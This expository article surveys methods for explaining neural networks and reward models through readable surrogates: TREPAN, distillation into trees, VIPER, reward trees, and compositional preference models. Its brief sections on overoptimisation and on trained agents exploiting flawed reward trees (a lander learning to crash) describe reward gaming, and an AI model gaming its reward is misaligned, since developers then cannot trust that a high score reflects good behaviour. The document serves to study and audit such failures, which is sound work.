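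TREPAN's trees also compare less favourably in size if one counts the conditions inside their M-of-N tests. In the thesis experiments on promoters, they contained an average of 105.5 conditions, compared with seven for C4.5's trees. TREPAN's accuracy was 87.4% against 85.0% for C4.5, but the difference was not significant, so a biologist might reasonably prefer the smaller trees.

A network that predicted the dollar–German mark exchange rate was right about the direction of the next day's change on 61.6% of 216 test days. TREPAN's tree, with only five tests, was right on 60.6%, and C4.5's tree, with 103 tests, on 52.8%, although the test period was too short for these differences to be significant. The fidelity of TREPAN's tree rose to about 80% with the first test and then stayed there, yet simulated trading on its predictions earned almost the same profits as trading on the network's. Craven's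 explanation is that most of the network's predictions were close to zero, so their sign flipped often, and the tree missed many of the flips but captured the large predicted moves. Fidelity counts disagreements over near-ties as heavily as any others, and it would do the same when a reward model gives two answers almost equal scores.

### Where the queries come from

TREPAN has to generate inputs, and its tree depends on which ones it generates. It draws each feature's value from the distribution of that feature in the training data. Craven also considered drawing evenly from all possible inputs, which suits someone who wants equal fidelity everywhere. He decided against it because a short tree often can't match a network everywhere, and he wanted it to match where real cases occur.

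This procedure draws each feature separately, however, so in a medical dataset with columns for sex and pregnancy it would produce pregnant men, and the network's labels for them would influence the tree. Craven reduced the problem by re-estimating the distributions at lower nodes, using only the training examples that reach them, whenever a statistical test showed a clear difference. Once the tree had split on sex, the invented men would no longer be pregnant. The procedure still misses dependencies between features that the tree hasn't tested. Craven also suggested using real unlabelled cases as queries in fields that have plenty of them, such as DNA sequences in molecular biology.

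Craven measured fidelity on held-out cases from the same source as the training data, so that the figure would reflect how often each kind of case occurs. This is sensible, but rare cases then hardly affect the figure.

Suppose a network screens loan applications mainly by income but refuses nearly everyone with a foreign address, and 2% of applicants have one. A tree that tests only income agrees with the network on 99% of the other applications and 10% of the foreign ones, so its overall fidelity is 0.98 × 99% + 0.02 × 10%, or about 97.2%. If the bank then opens an office abroad and half of its applications come from there, fidelity falls to 54.5%, although neither the network nor the tree has changed.

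TREPAN is likely to leave this gap open. Suppose half of all applications end at the leaf "high income, approve", and the network rejects the 2% of those that have foreign addresses. The leaf scores 0.5 × 0.02 = 0.01. Any leaf that 10% of applications reach with a fidelity of 85% scores 0.015 and is split first, so the tree may hit its size limit before TREPAN splits the high-income leaf by address.

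The rule for closing branches can also miss rare groups. With the 1996 settings, the formula in Craven's thesis requires about 52 inputs, all with the same label. If a group makes up 2% of the inputs on a branch, a sample of 52 has a 35% chance of containing none of its members. For a group that makes up 0.1%, the chance is 95%.

An assistant trained with a reward model may learn to write high-scoring answers of a kind that was rare in the preference data. A rule list with high fidelity on the preference data may then describe the reward model badly on those answers.

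### Why the work lost attention

Craven's thesis lists weaknesses he saw in the other methods of the time. Many required a special kind of network or special training. He objected that the user then gets a readable version of a network other than the one best suited to the problem. Most couldn't handle large networks or many inputs, and the most widely applicable methods tended to handle these worst. None gave the user a controlled way to trade fidelity for brevity, as TREPAN's size limit does.

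The practical incentive was also modest. Craven and Shavlik observed in *Using Neural Networks for Data Mining* (1997) that people seldom used neural networks for data mining because the models were hard to understand and slow to train. In *Rule Extraction: Where Do We Go from Here?* (1999), they concluded that nearly a decade of active research had made less impact than it should have. They still thought that the need for readable descriptions of complex models was greater than ever, and that the field could meet it if researchers addressed several commonly overlooked issues.

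That did not happen for some time. El Mekkaoui and colleagues reviewed 89 papers and found that interest had recently revived. They also found that most of the methods suit shallow networks, which have few layers, and that most take inputs in discrete categories.

Neural networks returned to prominence in the 2010s but these methods did not, and the general loss of interest in networks after the 1990s doesn't explain why. For methods that read weights, the growth of networks to millions of parameters is probably enough to explain it. TREPAN can query a network of any size, so the change in inputs was probably a greater obstacle for it.

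TREPAN's tests are readable on medical data because the features are readable. A doctor understands "cholesterol above 240". A small greyscale image of 100 by 100 pixels has 10,000 features, and a test such as "pixel 4,071 is brighter than 0.6" has no useful meaning to a reader, particularly as the object may be somewhere else in the next image. TREPAN's queries also work poorly for images and text. Drawing each pixel separately from its own distribution produces something like television static, and drawing each word by its frequency produces gibberish. A network will still label these inputs, but the labels reveal little about how it classifies real pictures or sentences. To use TREPAN on a reward model, a developer would need named features of an answer, such as its length or whether it cites a source, and a way to generate realistic new answers with those features.

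## Distilling networks into decision trees, 1996–2022

TREPAN trained a readable model on the answers of an opaque one. Statisticians arrived at the same idea because a group of decision trees that vote (an ensemble) usually predicts better than a single tree, but nobody can read dozens of trees at once. In 1996 Breiman and Shang proposed "born again trees", single trees that reproduce an ensemble's predictions. Domingos similarly generated many new examples, labelled them with an ensemble, and ran an ordinary rule learner on the result. According to *Using A Neural Network to Approximate An Ensemble of Classifiers*, his rules kept on average 60% of the ensemble's accuracy gain over rules learned directly from the data.

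Bucila, Caruana and Niculescu-Mizil (2006) trained a small model to imitate an ensemble in order to save computing power. They wanted models small and fast enough for a hearing aid, or for a company like Google that makes huge numbers of predictions, and they usually got them without a significant loss in performance. The small model was a neural network, so it was no easier to read than the ensemble. Hinton, Vinyals and Dean (2015) developed this work further in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network* and called their version distillation. Researchers now call the imitated model the teacher and the imitator the student.

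### What a teacher's probabilities add to the labels

A photo of a BMW is labeled only as a car. A trained network also gives a small probability to every wrong answer, and some of these probabilities are much larger than others. In an example from Hinton and colleagues, a network is very unlikely to mistake the BMW for a garbage truck, but still many times more likely to do that than to mistake it for a carrot. The student can learn from these ratios which things resemble each other. *On the Efficacy of Knowledge Distillation* (2019) adds that if several classes have high probabilities, the image probably lies close to the boundary between them.

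Very small probabilities have almost no effect on training, however. Hinton and colleagues describe a handwritten 2 that the teacher gives a one-in-a-million chance of being a 3 and a one-in-a-billion chance of being a 7. To make the difference count, they divide the network's raw score z for each class by a number T, the temperature, before turning the scores into probabilities:

q(i) = e^(z(i)/T) / (sum of e^(z(j)/T) over all classes j)

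If 2, 3 and 7 were the only classes, a temperature of 20 would change the three probabilities to about 0.54, 0.27 and 0.19. Training on these probabilities gives the student a stronger signal that this 2 looks more like a 3 than like a 7. The student uses the same temperature during training and a temperature of 1 afterwards.

"Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network" (2015) tested distillation on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. A large teacher network made 67 errors on the test images. A smaller student network made 146 when it trained on the labels alone, and 74 when it also had to match the teacher's softened probabilities. In another test, the student's training images included no 3s, and it misread 133 of the 1,010 threes in the test set. Adjusting a single number, the student's general tendency to answer "3", raised its accuracy on them to 98.6%. The student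 can only have learned about 3s from the probabilities of "3" that the teacher gave to other digits.

A reward model can supply the same kind of information. The label on a preference pair records only that the annotator picked A over B, but the reward model's probability may be 0.52 for one pair and 0.98 for another. A surrogate trained on these probabilities can distinguish near-ties from clear wins, whereas Craven's fidelity figure for the exchange-rate network counted them alike.

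Hinton and colleagues also found that the student usually did better if its training included the true labels, with a low weight. A small student can't copy its teacher exactly, and it helped if the student erred towards the correct answer. Training on the labels makes the student more accurate but less faithful to its teacher, so a developer who distils a reward model to find out what it has learned should probably leave the annotators' labels out.

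### A decision tree with a filter at each node

An ordinary decision tree tests one feature at a time, which works for medical records but not for pixels. Frosst and Hinton (2017), in *Distilling a Neural Network Into a Soft Decision Tree*, replaced each test with a filter that has one weight per pixel. At each branching point (node), the tree multiplies every pixel by its weight, adds up the products and a constant, and applies the sigmoid function to the total. If the total is 2, the image goes right with probability 0.88 and left with probability 0.12. These probabilities are why the tree is called "soft".

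Each leaf has a fixed list of probabilities for the ten digits. The tree's prediction comes from the leaf that the image is most likely to reach. Averaging over all the leaves would be slightly more accurate, but an explanation would have to include every filter in the tree. Frosst and Hinton chose the size of the tree in advance and trained all the filters and leaves together, as in a neural network. They also added a penalty for uneven splits, because otherwise some nodes got stuck sending almost every image the same way.

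| Data | Levels in tree | Tree trained on labels | Distilled tree | Teacher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST digits | 8 | 94.45% | 96.76% | 99.21% |
| Connect 4 positions | 8 | 78.63% | 80.60% | not reported |
| Printed letters, as numerical attributes | 9 | 78.0% | 81.0% | 95.9% |

On MNIST, distillation closed about half the gap in test accuracy between the directly trained tree and the teacher, but on the letters it closed only about a sixth. The teacher's probabilities make up for only some of the shortage of training examples at the lower nodes.

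Some filters in a tree of pixel filters are easier to read than others. Some of the filters in Frosst and Hinton's trees can be explained in terms a person can check. In their small four-level MNIST tree, one node near the bottom has only 3s and 8s left to separate, and its filter responds to ink in the two places where an extra stroke would turn a 3 into an 8. In their Connect 4 tree, the first filter separates games played at the edges of the board from games played in the centre.

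However, the accuracies in the table come from much larger trees. An eight-level tree has 255 filters, and explaining one prediction means looking at eight of them, each with 784 weights. Filters near the top have to separate mixtures of many digits, so they are less likely to have a simple description. Interpreting a filter also depends on viewing it as a picture, which is why Frosst and Hinton concentrated on spatial data. For the letter data, a filter is just a list of weights. A soft tree distilled from a reward model would probably have the same problem, because the numbers inside a language model have no names or spatial arrangement.

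Frosst and Hinton don't report fidelity, but their accuracy figures imply that the MNIST tree and its teacher agree on between 96.0% and 97.6% of test images. The teacher misclassifies only 0.79% of those images, and a tree with this accuracy might copy all of its mistakes or none. They meant the tree to replace the network, so this mattered little to them, but it would matter a great deal to someone using the tree to find the network's mistakes.

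Schaaf and colleagues kept single-feature tests and changed how the network was trained. They found that fitting an ordinary tree to a trained network usually gives unsatisfactory accuracy and fidelity. Each test in such a tree splits the input space parallel to an axis, while a network's boundaries usually run at an angle. One part of their training penalty pushes most weights towards zero, so that each unit depends on few features and its boundary runs nearly parallel to an axis. The other part keeps the units' weight vectors at right angles to one another, so that they don't all use the same features. The method only helps developers who can still retrain the network.

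### VIPER

In reinforcement learning, a program uses trial and error to learn a policy, which is a rule for choosing an action in each situation (state). In *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction*, Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama (2018) distilled neural policies into decision trees with an algorithm called VIPER. They used trees more to verify policies than to make them readable, since existing tools can check a tree for errors far more easily than a network.

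Copying a policy is harder than copying a classifier, because each action affects which states come next. If a tree learns only from states that the network visits, its first small mistake may lead to a state for which it has no examples. DAgger, an earlier method from 2011, avoids this by letting the student play and having the teacher supply the correct actions. VIPER adds a weight for each state:

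1. The current policy plays several games, and the program records the states. In the first round, the network itself plays.
2. The program records which action the network would take in each state and adds these examples to those from earlier rounds.
3. It draws a new training sample, in which states with a higher weight appear more often.
4. It trains an ordinary decision tree on the sample.
5. After many rounds (80 rounds of ten games each for the video game Pong), it keeps the tree that plays best.

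The weight of a state s is V(s) − min Q(s, a), where V(s) is the total reward expected if the network plays on from s, Q(s, a) is the reward expected if the player first takes action a and the network plays on from there, and the minimum is over all actions. The weight is therefore the expected reward lost by taking the worst action. In Pong, if the ball is far away and the worst move lowers the expected score only from 20 to 19.9, the weight is 0.1. If the ball is about to pass the paddle and the worst move lowers the expected score from 20 to 18, the weight is 2, and this state appears twenty times as often in the sample as the first.

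Bastani and colleagues designed a small game to show why the weights matter. In it, a policy that always moves left matches the expert in every state but one, yet earns no reward. A policy that always moves right earns almost the maximum reward but disagrees with the expert in nearly every state it visits, so fidelity would rank it below the worse policy.

| Task | Nodes in tree | Tree's score | Network's score |
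|---|---|---|---|
| Atari Pong | 769 | 21 | 21 |
| Simplified Pong against a wall | 31 | 250 | 250 |
| Balancing a pole on a cart | 3 | 200 | 200 |
| Half-cheetah (a simulated running robot) | 9,757 | 4,014 | 4,189 |

The first three scores are the highest possible. DAgger also produced a Pong tree with a perfect score, but it had 7,967 nodes, about ten times as many. The Pong tree's inputs were named quantities such as the ball's position and speed, while its teacher's input was the screen image.

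Bastani and colleagues used a program to search for starting positions from which the tree would lose the simplified Pong. Although the tree had a perfect average score over 50 trial games, the program found that when the ball starts near the edge of the screen, the paddle swings back and forth and may miss it. They fixed this by adding one test at the top of the tree, and found that a slightly longer paddle would also work. With either change, they could prove in under five seconds that the tree never loses if the ball starts in the upper half of the screen and moves at or above a minimum vertical speed.

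The other proofs are narrower. The proof for the pole covers only the first ten time steps and uses simplified physics. For Atari Pong, the researchers had no exact description of how the game works, so they could only calculate how far the inputs can change before the tree picks a different action. This took under three seconds per state. On a comparable network, the best available tool took between 12 and 649 seconds for four of the five states tested and produced no result for the fifth within an hour.

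None of these proofs applies to the neural networks. The tree's losing position was a fault its teacher didn't have, and Bastani and colleagues acknowledge that they can't know whether the teacher has other faults. So a verified tree is a good replacement for a network but weak evidence about the network itself.

### Reward functions in the form of trees

VIPER's trees describe what to do, but a developer may care more about what the training rewards. Bewley and Lecue (2021), in *Interpretable Preference-based Reinforcement Learning with Tree-Structured Reward Functions*, learned a reward tree directly from people's choices. An annotator watches two recorded attempts at a task and picks the better one, much as other annotators choose between two answers. The tree itself is the reward model, so there is no neural reward model to imitate.

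The tree gives a reward to every time step of an attempt. It tests named quantities, for example whether the distance to the goal is below 1.16, and each leaf has a reward value. The reward for the whole attempt is the sum over its steps.

Because the annotators judge whole attempts, the method has to divide the credit among individual steps. It first turns their choices into one score per attempt, using a close relative of the Bradley–Terry model. It then spreads each score evenly over the attempt's steps and sets the reward of each leaf to the average of the steps in that leaf. Suppose a preferred attempt and a rejected attempt each have ten steps, with scores of 10 and 0. The preferred attempt spends eight steps near the goal and two away from it, and the rejected one spends two near it and eight away. If one leaf holds the steps near the goal and another holds the rest, their rewards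 are 0.8 and 0.2.

The program builds the tree by repeatedly adding the test that most reduces the spread of values within the leaves. When the tree reaches a size limit, the program removes tests one by one. It then keeps the version that best fits the annotators' choices after a penalty for each leaf.

Bewley and Lecue tried four simulated tasks: balancing a pendulum, landing a spacecraft, driving a car to a goal, and crossing a maze to reach food while avoiding lava. Each task used 600 to 620 labelled pairs, which take a person about an hour to label. When the labels came from a known reward function, agents trained on the learned trees did as well on the pendulum and the car as an agent trained on the known function, and slightly worse on the other two tasks. When the labels came from 62 people, agents still did almost as well on the pendulum and the spacecraft but failed on the car and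 the maze.

The first two tests in the car's tree sensibly reward being close to the goal, but further tests penalise leaving a narrow horizontal corridor or reward facing away from the goal. The car always starts facing right, so in most of the successful attempts in the data, the goal lay straight ahead and the car never left the corridor. The method therefore rewarded staying in the corridor as well as being close to the goal. As a result, some trained cars drove straight ahead even when the goal was behind them.

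This failure is similar to the bias of neural reward models towards lists and length. Bharadwaj and colleagues could only measure that bias by rewriting answers, but here a person can see the mistake by reading the tree. The rules have perfect fidelity to the reward because they compute it, but they misdescribe what the annotators wanted.

The timing of the labels also mattered. In one run, a single participant labelled the spacecraft's attempts as it trained, and the reward function stayed fixed after the first 100. It rewarded being close to the ground at any speed, so the agent learned to crash. When the participant spread the same number of labels over more of the training, the tree came to penalise fast descents, and the landings became softer.

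Bewley, Lawry and colleagues (2022), in *Reward Learning with Trees*, compared reward trees with neural reward models on three simulated aircraft tasks. Each model learned from 1,000 choices between attempts, labelled by formulas rather than people. They also tried a new way to grow the tree, by adding the test that most reduces the number of wrongly predicted choices. The table shows each agent's loss, on a scale where 0 is as good as training on the true formula and 1 is as bad as acting at random.

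| Task | Neural network | Tree, new method | Tree, original method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fly in formation with another jet | 0.000 | 0.120 | 0.284 |
| Chase a turning jet | −0.030 | 0.040 | 0.126 |
| Land, using another jet as a reference | 0.014 | 0.050 | 0.062 |

These are medians over ten runs. The network was better each time, but the trees had only about 20 leaves. The gap was largest for formation flying, which has the simplest formula, a weighted sum. This is as expected, since a tree can only approximate a slope with steps. For formation flying and landing, the new trees predicted more of the choices correctly than the networks did, but the agents trained on them flew worse, so a good match with the preference labels doesn't guarantee a good agent.

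Bewley and colleagues' best tree for the chase has 17 leaves. It contains the most important rule in the formula that served as the annotator, a heavy penalty below an altitude of 50. It misses the ideal distance of 20 from the other jet, because the lowest distance in any of its tests is 43.3, and it includes some quantities that the formula doesn't use. The researchers traced the low-altitude penalty to 30 time steps in four attempts, and to 49 comparisons in which the formula had rejected the low flight every time.

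### Rudin's objection

Bewley and colleagues preferred a readable reward function to an explanation of an opaque one, citing Rudin (2018). In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, Rudin argued that courts and hospitals should not rely on an opaque model paired with a simpler one that explains its decisions.

If the explanation matched the opaque model on every input, she wrote, nobody would need the opaque model. If it does not match everywhere, some explanations are wrong, and users don't know which. In her example, a surrogate has 90% fidelity, so one explanation in ten is wrong, and in her view a user can trust neither the explanations nor the model.

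Rudin added that a surrogate can have high fidelity for the wrong reasons. COMPAS is a commercial tool that American courts use to predict whether a person will be arrested again. The news organisation ProPublica fitted a linear model to COMPAS scores, found that this model depended on race, and accused COMPAS of depending on race too. But Rudin thinks it quite possible that COMPAS does not depend on race, except through the correlation of race with age and criminal history.

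Suppose a model flags everyone with at least three previous arrests and has no information about race. In a dataset with two racial groups of equal size, 95% of one group and 5% of the other have that many arrests. The rule "flag members of the first group" then has a fidelity of 95%, although the model doesn't use group membership.

Much of the evidence from extraction supports Rudin. A surrogate can hide a model's mistakes and add new ones. Lal and Mithal's short rule lists missed about half of the errors that two of their networks made, and VIPER's tree for simplified Pong had a fault that the network lacked.

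The first half of Rudin's argument is less convincing as an objection to distillation. The network may be unnecessary once a good tree exists, but it can still be needed to find that tree. The MNIST tree was more accurate when it learned from the network than from the labels. Frosst and Hinton, and Bastani and colleagues, proposed using their trees in place of the networks, which is close to what Rudin recommends.

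This only works if the readable model is accurate enough. Rudin says it often is when the data consist of meaningful features. In a project on power failures in New York, the accuracy of different algorithms differed by at most 1%. A model with three rules about age and past crimes predicts new arrests as well as COMPAS, which uses more than 130 factors. The perfect scores in Pong and the small gaps in the aircraft tasks fit this view, since those trees also used meaningful features. On raw pixels, the distilled MNIST tree made about four times as many errors as its teacher. Rudin believes some readability is possible for images without a loss of accuracy, but a soft tree doesn't achieve that. Text is probably more like raw pixels than like meaningful features such as age, unless someone first turns it into named features.

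Surrogates are easier to defend as auditing tools, because an auditor usually can't choose the model. A regulator, or a developer who wants to know what last year's reward model taught an assistant, has to examine the model that was in use, so building a readable one wouldn't answer their question. For this purpose the surrogate only has to suggest things to check. In the invented arrest case, the auditor could change the group on every record, run the model again, see that none of the flags changed, and drop the rule about groups. A wrong rule would then waste some of the auditor's time but do no further harm. Bastani and colleagues did much the same when they looked for the tree's losing position in the original network and found that it wasn't there.

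I find this defence only partly successful, because checking removes false rules but does not reveal missing ones, such as a rule for some rare case. Checking also requires access to the model, and outsiders may have only a list of its past scores. Rudin suggested calling surrogates "summaries of predictions" or "trends" instead of explanations. This seems right for any principle extracted from a reward model but not yet tested on it.

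### Later work

These results are now mainly of historical interest. *MAVIPER* (2022) adapted VIPER to games with several players. *Optimal Decision Tree Policies for Markov Decision Processes* (2023) showed that VIPER's trees, though much smaller than DAgger's, don't achieve the best possible balance between size and score. According to *Interpretable and Editable Programmatic Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning* (2024), VIPER's large trees are explainable only in the sense that a person can look up which tests led to an action, but can't work through the whole tree unaided. That paper also describes newer methods that learn short sets of rules about the objects in a game, or that ask a large language model to explain a policy.

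Distillation is still widely used, mostly to make models smaller, though some researchers use it to make them readable. *Knowledge Distillation from Neural Networks to Differentiable Logic Networks* (2026) trains networks of logical operations to match a teacher's outputs. *Towards a theory of model distillation* (2024) gives an algorithm that turns a neural network into a decision tree, with a running time that grows only moderately with the size of the problem. The algorithm needs access to the network's internals and assumes that the network already represents the steps of the tree in a simple form.

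Like TREPAN, reward trees need named features, so they can't be applied directly to chat assistants. Starting in 2023, researchers used language models to score answers on named qualities and fitted simple models of preference to those scores.

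## Preference models built from named features, 2023–2026

A language model can score answers on named qualities, such as factual accuracy or level of detail, and a simple statistical fit can then estimate how much each quality counts in the annotators' choices. The resulting reward model consists of the language model's scoring and a short list of weights, one for each quality.

### How a compositional preference model works

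In *Compositional Preference Models for Aligning LMs* (2023), Go, Kruszewski and colleagues chose 13 features by hand. Eight are good qualities: helpfulness, specificity, factuality, relevance, readability, ease of understanding, enough detail, and a grasp of what the asker meant. The other five are faults: bias, repetition, excessive length, ignoring the asker's context, and ignoring the asker's individual preferences. A fourteenth feature is answer length, which a program can count.

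The method has three steps:

1. A language model gives every answer in the preference data a mark from 1 to 10 on each feature. A separate prompt describes each feature and what the lowest and highest marks mean.
2. A program rescales the marks so that each feature has an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 over the training data.
3. Logistic regression finds the weights that best predict the annotators' choices.

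Write z₁(a) for the rescaled mark of answer a on the first feature and λ₁ for the weight of that feature. Then

P(a preferred to b) = sigmoid(λ₁[z₁(a) − z₁(b)] + … + λ₁₄[z₁₄(a) − z₁₄(b)])

This is the Bradley–Terry formula with r(a) = λ₁z₁(a) + … + λ₁₄z₁₄(a). Fitting it to the choices sets only the 14 weights λ₁ to λ₁₄, whereas fitting an ordinary reward model adjusts a whole network. Go and colleagues also penalise large weights, so a feature that helps little gets a weight near 0.

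### An invented example with three features

Suppose a model compares two answers to a question about boiling eggs using only accuracy, detail and clarity. Answer A is short and clear, while answer B is long and slightly less accurate.

| | Accuracy | Detail | Clarity | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average mark in the training data | 6 | 5 | 7 | |
| Standard deviation | 2 | 2 | 1 | |
| Weight | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.3 | |
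| Marks for A | 8 | 4 | 8 | |
| Marks for B | 7 | 9 | 6 | |
| Rescaled marks for A | 1.0 | −0.5 | 1.0 | |
| Rescaled marks for B | 0.5 | 2.0 | −1.0 | |
| Weight × rescaled mark, A | 0.80 | −0.25 | 0.30 | 0.85 |
| Weight × rescaled mark, B | 0.40 | 1.00 | −0.30 | 1.10 |

A leads by 0.40 on accuracy and 0.60 on clarity, but B leads by 1.25 on detail. B therefore leads by 0.25 overall, so the model predicts a 0.56 probability that the annotator picks B.

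A developer who thinks detail counts for too much can change its weight directly. Halving it to 0.25 gives A a reward of 0.975 and B a reward of 0.60, so the predicted choice switches to A. Each weight also determines exactly how much its feature changes the predicted odds. If two answers differ only in accuracy, a lead of one standard deviation multiplies the odds of being chosen by e^0.8, or about 2.2.

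### Prediction, transfer and overoptimisation

Go and colleagues used 20,000 pairs from each of two public datasets. In HH-RLHF, annotators chose between answers written by AI assistants, while SHP contains pairs of human replies to Reddit posts. They tried two scorers, GPT-3.5 and the smaller open model Flan-T5-XL. For comparison, they fine-tuned Flan-T5-XL on the same pairs as an ordinary reward model.

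In *Dataset Featurization* (Bravansky, Kubon and colleagues, 2025), a preference model with these 14 features predicted 68.9% of held-out choices in HH-RLHF and 65.9% in SHP. In *Interpretability Is Not Just a Tax* (Wang, Mu and colleagues, 2026), an ordinary reward model with a single trained output reached 70.7% on SHP. The two SHP figures may not come from the same test pairs, but they suggest that using 14 readable features lowers accuracy by a few percentage points.

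Go and colleagues tested the models mainly by the answers they select. A small language model wrote 16 answers to each prompt, and the preference model picked the one it scored highest. Claude 2, which had no part in scoring the features, then compared this answer with one chosen at random from the 16. The table shows how often Claude 2 preferred the selected answer.

| Model that selects the answer | HH-RLHF | SHP |
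|---|---|---|
| 14 features, marked by GPT-3.5 | 81.0% | 67.2% |
| 14 features, marked by Flan-T5-XL | 74.2% | 58.0% |
| Ordinary reward model, same network and data | 58.8% | 56.4% |
| Ordinary reward model trained on much more data | 82.9% | 61.9% |

With the same network and data, the named features were 15 points better on HH-RLHF. On SHP the difference was smaller than either figure's standard error. The GPT-3.5 results come from a single round of sampling. In the last row, an ordinary reward model with enough data did slightly better on HH-RLHF than any of the compositional models, which suggests that named features help most when preference data are scarce.

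Splitting the judgement into features seems to account for only a small part of the gain. Go and colleagues still got a win rate of 70.7% on HH-RLHF with a single feature, Flan-T5-XL's score for helpfulness. The win rate was 71.5% with three features, 75.4% with six and 74.2% with all 14, with standard errors of about three points. So about 12 of the 15 points gained come from using a language model's overall helpfulness score instead of fine-tuning the model on 20,000 pairs.

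The compositional models were also more stable. Go and colleagues trained each kind of model twice, on separate halves of the data, and used one copy to select answers. The two copies' scores stayed much closer together for the compositional models than for the ordinary one, and about 500 pairs were enough to make the compositional models consistent. To test transfer, the researchers selected answers with reward models trained on larger and more varied datasets, then compared those models' scores with the scores from the compositional and ordinary models. The compositional models' scores again stayed closer.

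Overoptimisation occurs when developers optimise hard for an imperfect score, and the score keeps rising while the quality it stands for levels off or falls. To measure this, Go and colleagues treated a well-trained reward model as the truth and trained the other models on pairs it had labelled. They then used each trained model to pick the best of n answers, for n up to 256, and compared the average score it gave with the average true score as n grew.

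A rank correlation of 1 means that the true score rose whenever the trained model's score did. The compositional model with Flan-T5-XL had a correlation of 0.93 on both datasets. The ordinary reward model had 0.67 on HH-RLHF and 0.06 on SHP, so on SHP stronger selection had almost no consistent relation to the true score. The compositional model with GPT-3.5 reached 0.98 and above, but it was tested only up to n = 16, where overoptimisation has barely begun.

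A likely reason for the difference is that a score made of 14 features has fewer accidental patterns to exploit than a score from a whole network. The test was fairly easy, however, because the language model that wrote the answers never trained against the score and so could not learn what makes GPT-3.5 or Flan-T5-XL give high marks to a bad answer.

### Features proposed by a program

People chose the 14 features and may have missed some or included useless ones. Bravansky and colleagues tried to replace this step with a program. GPT-4o compares each text in a dataset with five others and lists five features that set it apart. The program groups similar proposals, keeps one from each group, and drops any feature that occurs in fewer than 5% of the texts. It then builds the final list one feature at a time. At each step, it adds the feature that most improves another language model's ability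 to predict the texts when that model is told which features each text has.

To apply this to preferences, Bravansky and colleagues ran the program on 1,000 chosen answers from each dataset. They then followed Go and colleagues' method, using GPT-4 to score answers on the new features. The win rates come from GPT-4 Turbo comparing selected answers with random ones.

| Features | Accuracy, HH-RLHF | Accuracy, SHP | Win rate, HH-RLHF | Win rate, SHP |
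|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 hand-picked | 68.9% | 65.9% | 81% | 56.2% |
| 5 automatic | 63.6% | 61.9% | 83% | 65.1% |
| 14 automatic | 65.5% | 65.8% | 82% | 68.5% |
| 50 automatic | 68.1% | 67.9% | 80% | 55% |

On SHP, 14 automatic features matched the accuracy of the 14 hand-picked ones, and 50 beat them by two points. On HH-RLHF, even 50 automatic features were slightly less accurate than the 14 hand-picked ones. Win rates on HH-RLHF barely differed. On SHP, the 50-feature model had the highest accuracy but the lowest win rate, so predicting the choices more accurately did not lead to selecting better answers.

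The weights are as easy to read as the features. On HH-RLHF, the largest in absolute value are for "includes educational content" (0.283), "implies a misunderstanding" (−0.215) and "is structured with clear, distinct sections" (0.206). On SHP, "conveys surprise or unexpectedness" ranks first (0.217), and a playful, whimsical tone is also near the top (0.159). Reddit readers plausibly reward surprise, though few people would have listed it as a feature of a helpful answer. Other features, such as "focuses on human behavior and nationality" (−0.122), are hard to turn into a principle.

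The program chooses features by how well they describe the answers rather than how well they explain the choices between them. It can therefore omit a rare quality that annotators care about and keep many features that they ignore. Inverse Constitutional AI (Findeis et al.) instead selects its principles by how well they reproduce the labels.

### Weights that depend on the prompt

A compositional model gives each feature the same weight for every prompt, so detail counts as much in a request for a joke as in a tax question. ArmoRM, a reward model that Haoxiang Wang and colleagues released in 2024, lets the weights vary. It has several scoring heads, which are small output layers on top of one language model, and each head learns to predict ratings of one named quality, such as helpfulness, verbosity or safety. Another small network sets each head's weight based on the prompt. ArmoRM doesn't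 need to prompt a language model to rate each answer, so scoring takes little compute. Each head is named for the ratings it was trained on, but it may respond to something else on unfamiliar answers.

Ratings of separate qualities are expensive to collect. The mixtures of scoring experts that Wang, Mu and colleagues studied learn from ordinary preference pairs, and the researchers name the experts afterwards. An expert is again a scoring head. For prompt x, a router network gives each expert k a weight π_k(x), the weights add up to 1, and the reward is the weighted average of the experts' scores:

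r(x, a) = π₁(x)r₁(x, a) + π₂(x)r₂(x, a) + …

In ordinary training, the router weighted the experts almost evenly and they behaved alike, so they had no distinct roles to name. Wang and colleagues added three training penalties. The first pushes the router to concentrate on a few experts for each prompt. The second pushes it to use all experts about equally over many prompts, because otherwise it could send every prompt to the same one. The third penalises any two experts whose score differences rise and fall together.

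They tested the result on SHP, whose posts come from 16 forums that they grouped into academic, professional, cooking and fiction. The five experts never saw these categories in training. Afterwards, each expert got the name of the category that was most common among the 50 prompts for which the router gave it the most weight. The researchers then checked the names in several ways:

- Coverage is the share of the four categories that at least one expert is named after.
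- Purity is the share of an expert's top 50 test prompts that belong to its category.
- Specialisation is an expert's accuracy on its own category minus the average accuracy of all experts there.

| | Accuracy | Coverage | Purity | Specialisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One scoring head | 70.7% | | | |
| Ordinary mixture | 72.9% | 67% | 60.8% | −0.4 points |
| MiCRo, an earlier mixture | 72.6% | 42% | 50.3% | 0.2 points |
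| Sparse mixture | 70.2% | 100% | 84.8% | 5.6 points |

Purity alone would be weak evidence that a name describes an expert, because a router could sort prompts by topic and send them to experts that all score answers the same way. The name "cooking" would then describe only the router's sorting. The specialisation score rules this out for the sparse mixture. Wang and colleagues also report that changing the routing weights by hand shifted the model's preferences in the way the experts' names suggested. When they retrained only the router, on 50 examples of new preferences, the sparse mixture gained 25.8 points on RPR, a personalisation benchmark, while the same model without the penalties gained 9.6.

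Using named experts made the sparse mixture two to three points less accurate than the other mixtures. Most of the loss was in the broad academic and professional categories, where the router often failed to give the most weight to the best expert.

These names indicate only which topics each expert handles, not what it rewards. For example, a question about crushing garlic goes to the cooking expert with a weight of 0.877, but that doesn't show whether the expert gives higher scores for chemistry or for brevity. Recovering a principle would take a further step, such as fitting named features to each expert's scores.

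### A constitution turned into 329 features

*From Constitutions to Control* (Gaebler, Isley and colleagues, September 2026) takes its features from Claude's constitution, Anthropic's public description of how its Claude models should behave. The researchers used Claude Opus 4.7 to break the document into 329 rubric items, each with a quotation from the constitution, a definition, a scoring scale and notes for the grader. About 60% of the items concern avoiding harm or being helpful, and the rest cover topics such as honesty, human oversight and moral judgement.

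One item measures whether an answer stays firm when the user argues cleverly for crossing one of the constitution's absolute limits. An answer scores 0 if it stays firm or the user made no such argument, 1 if it wavers, and 2 if it treats the argument as potentially decisive.

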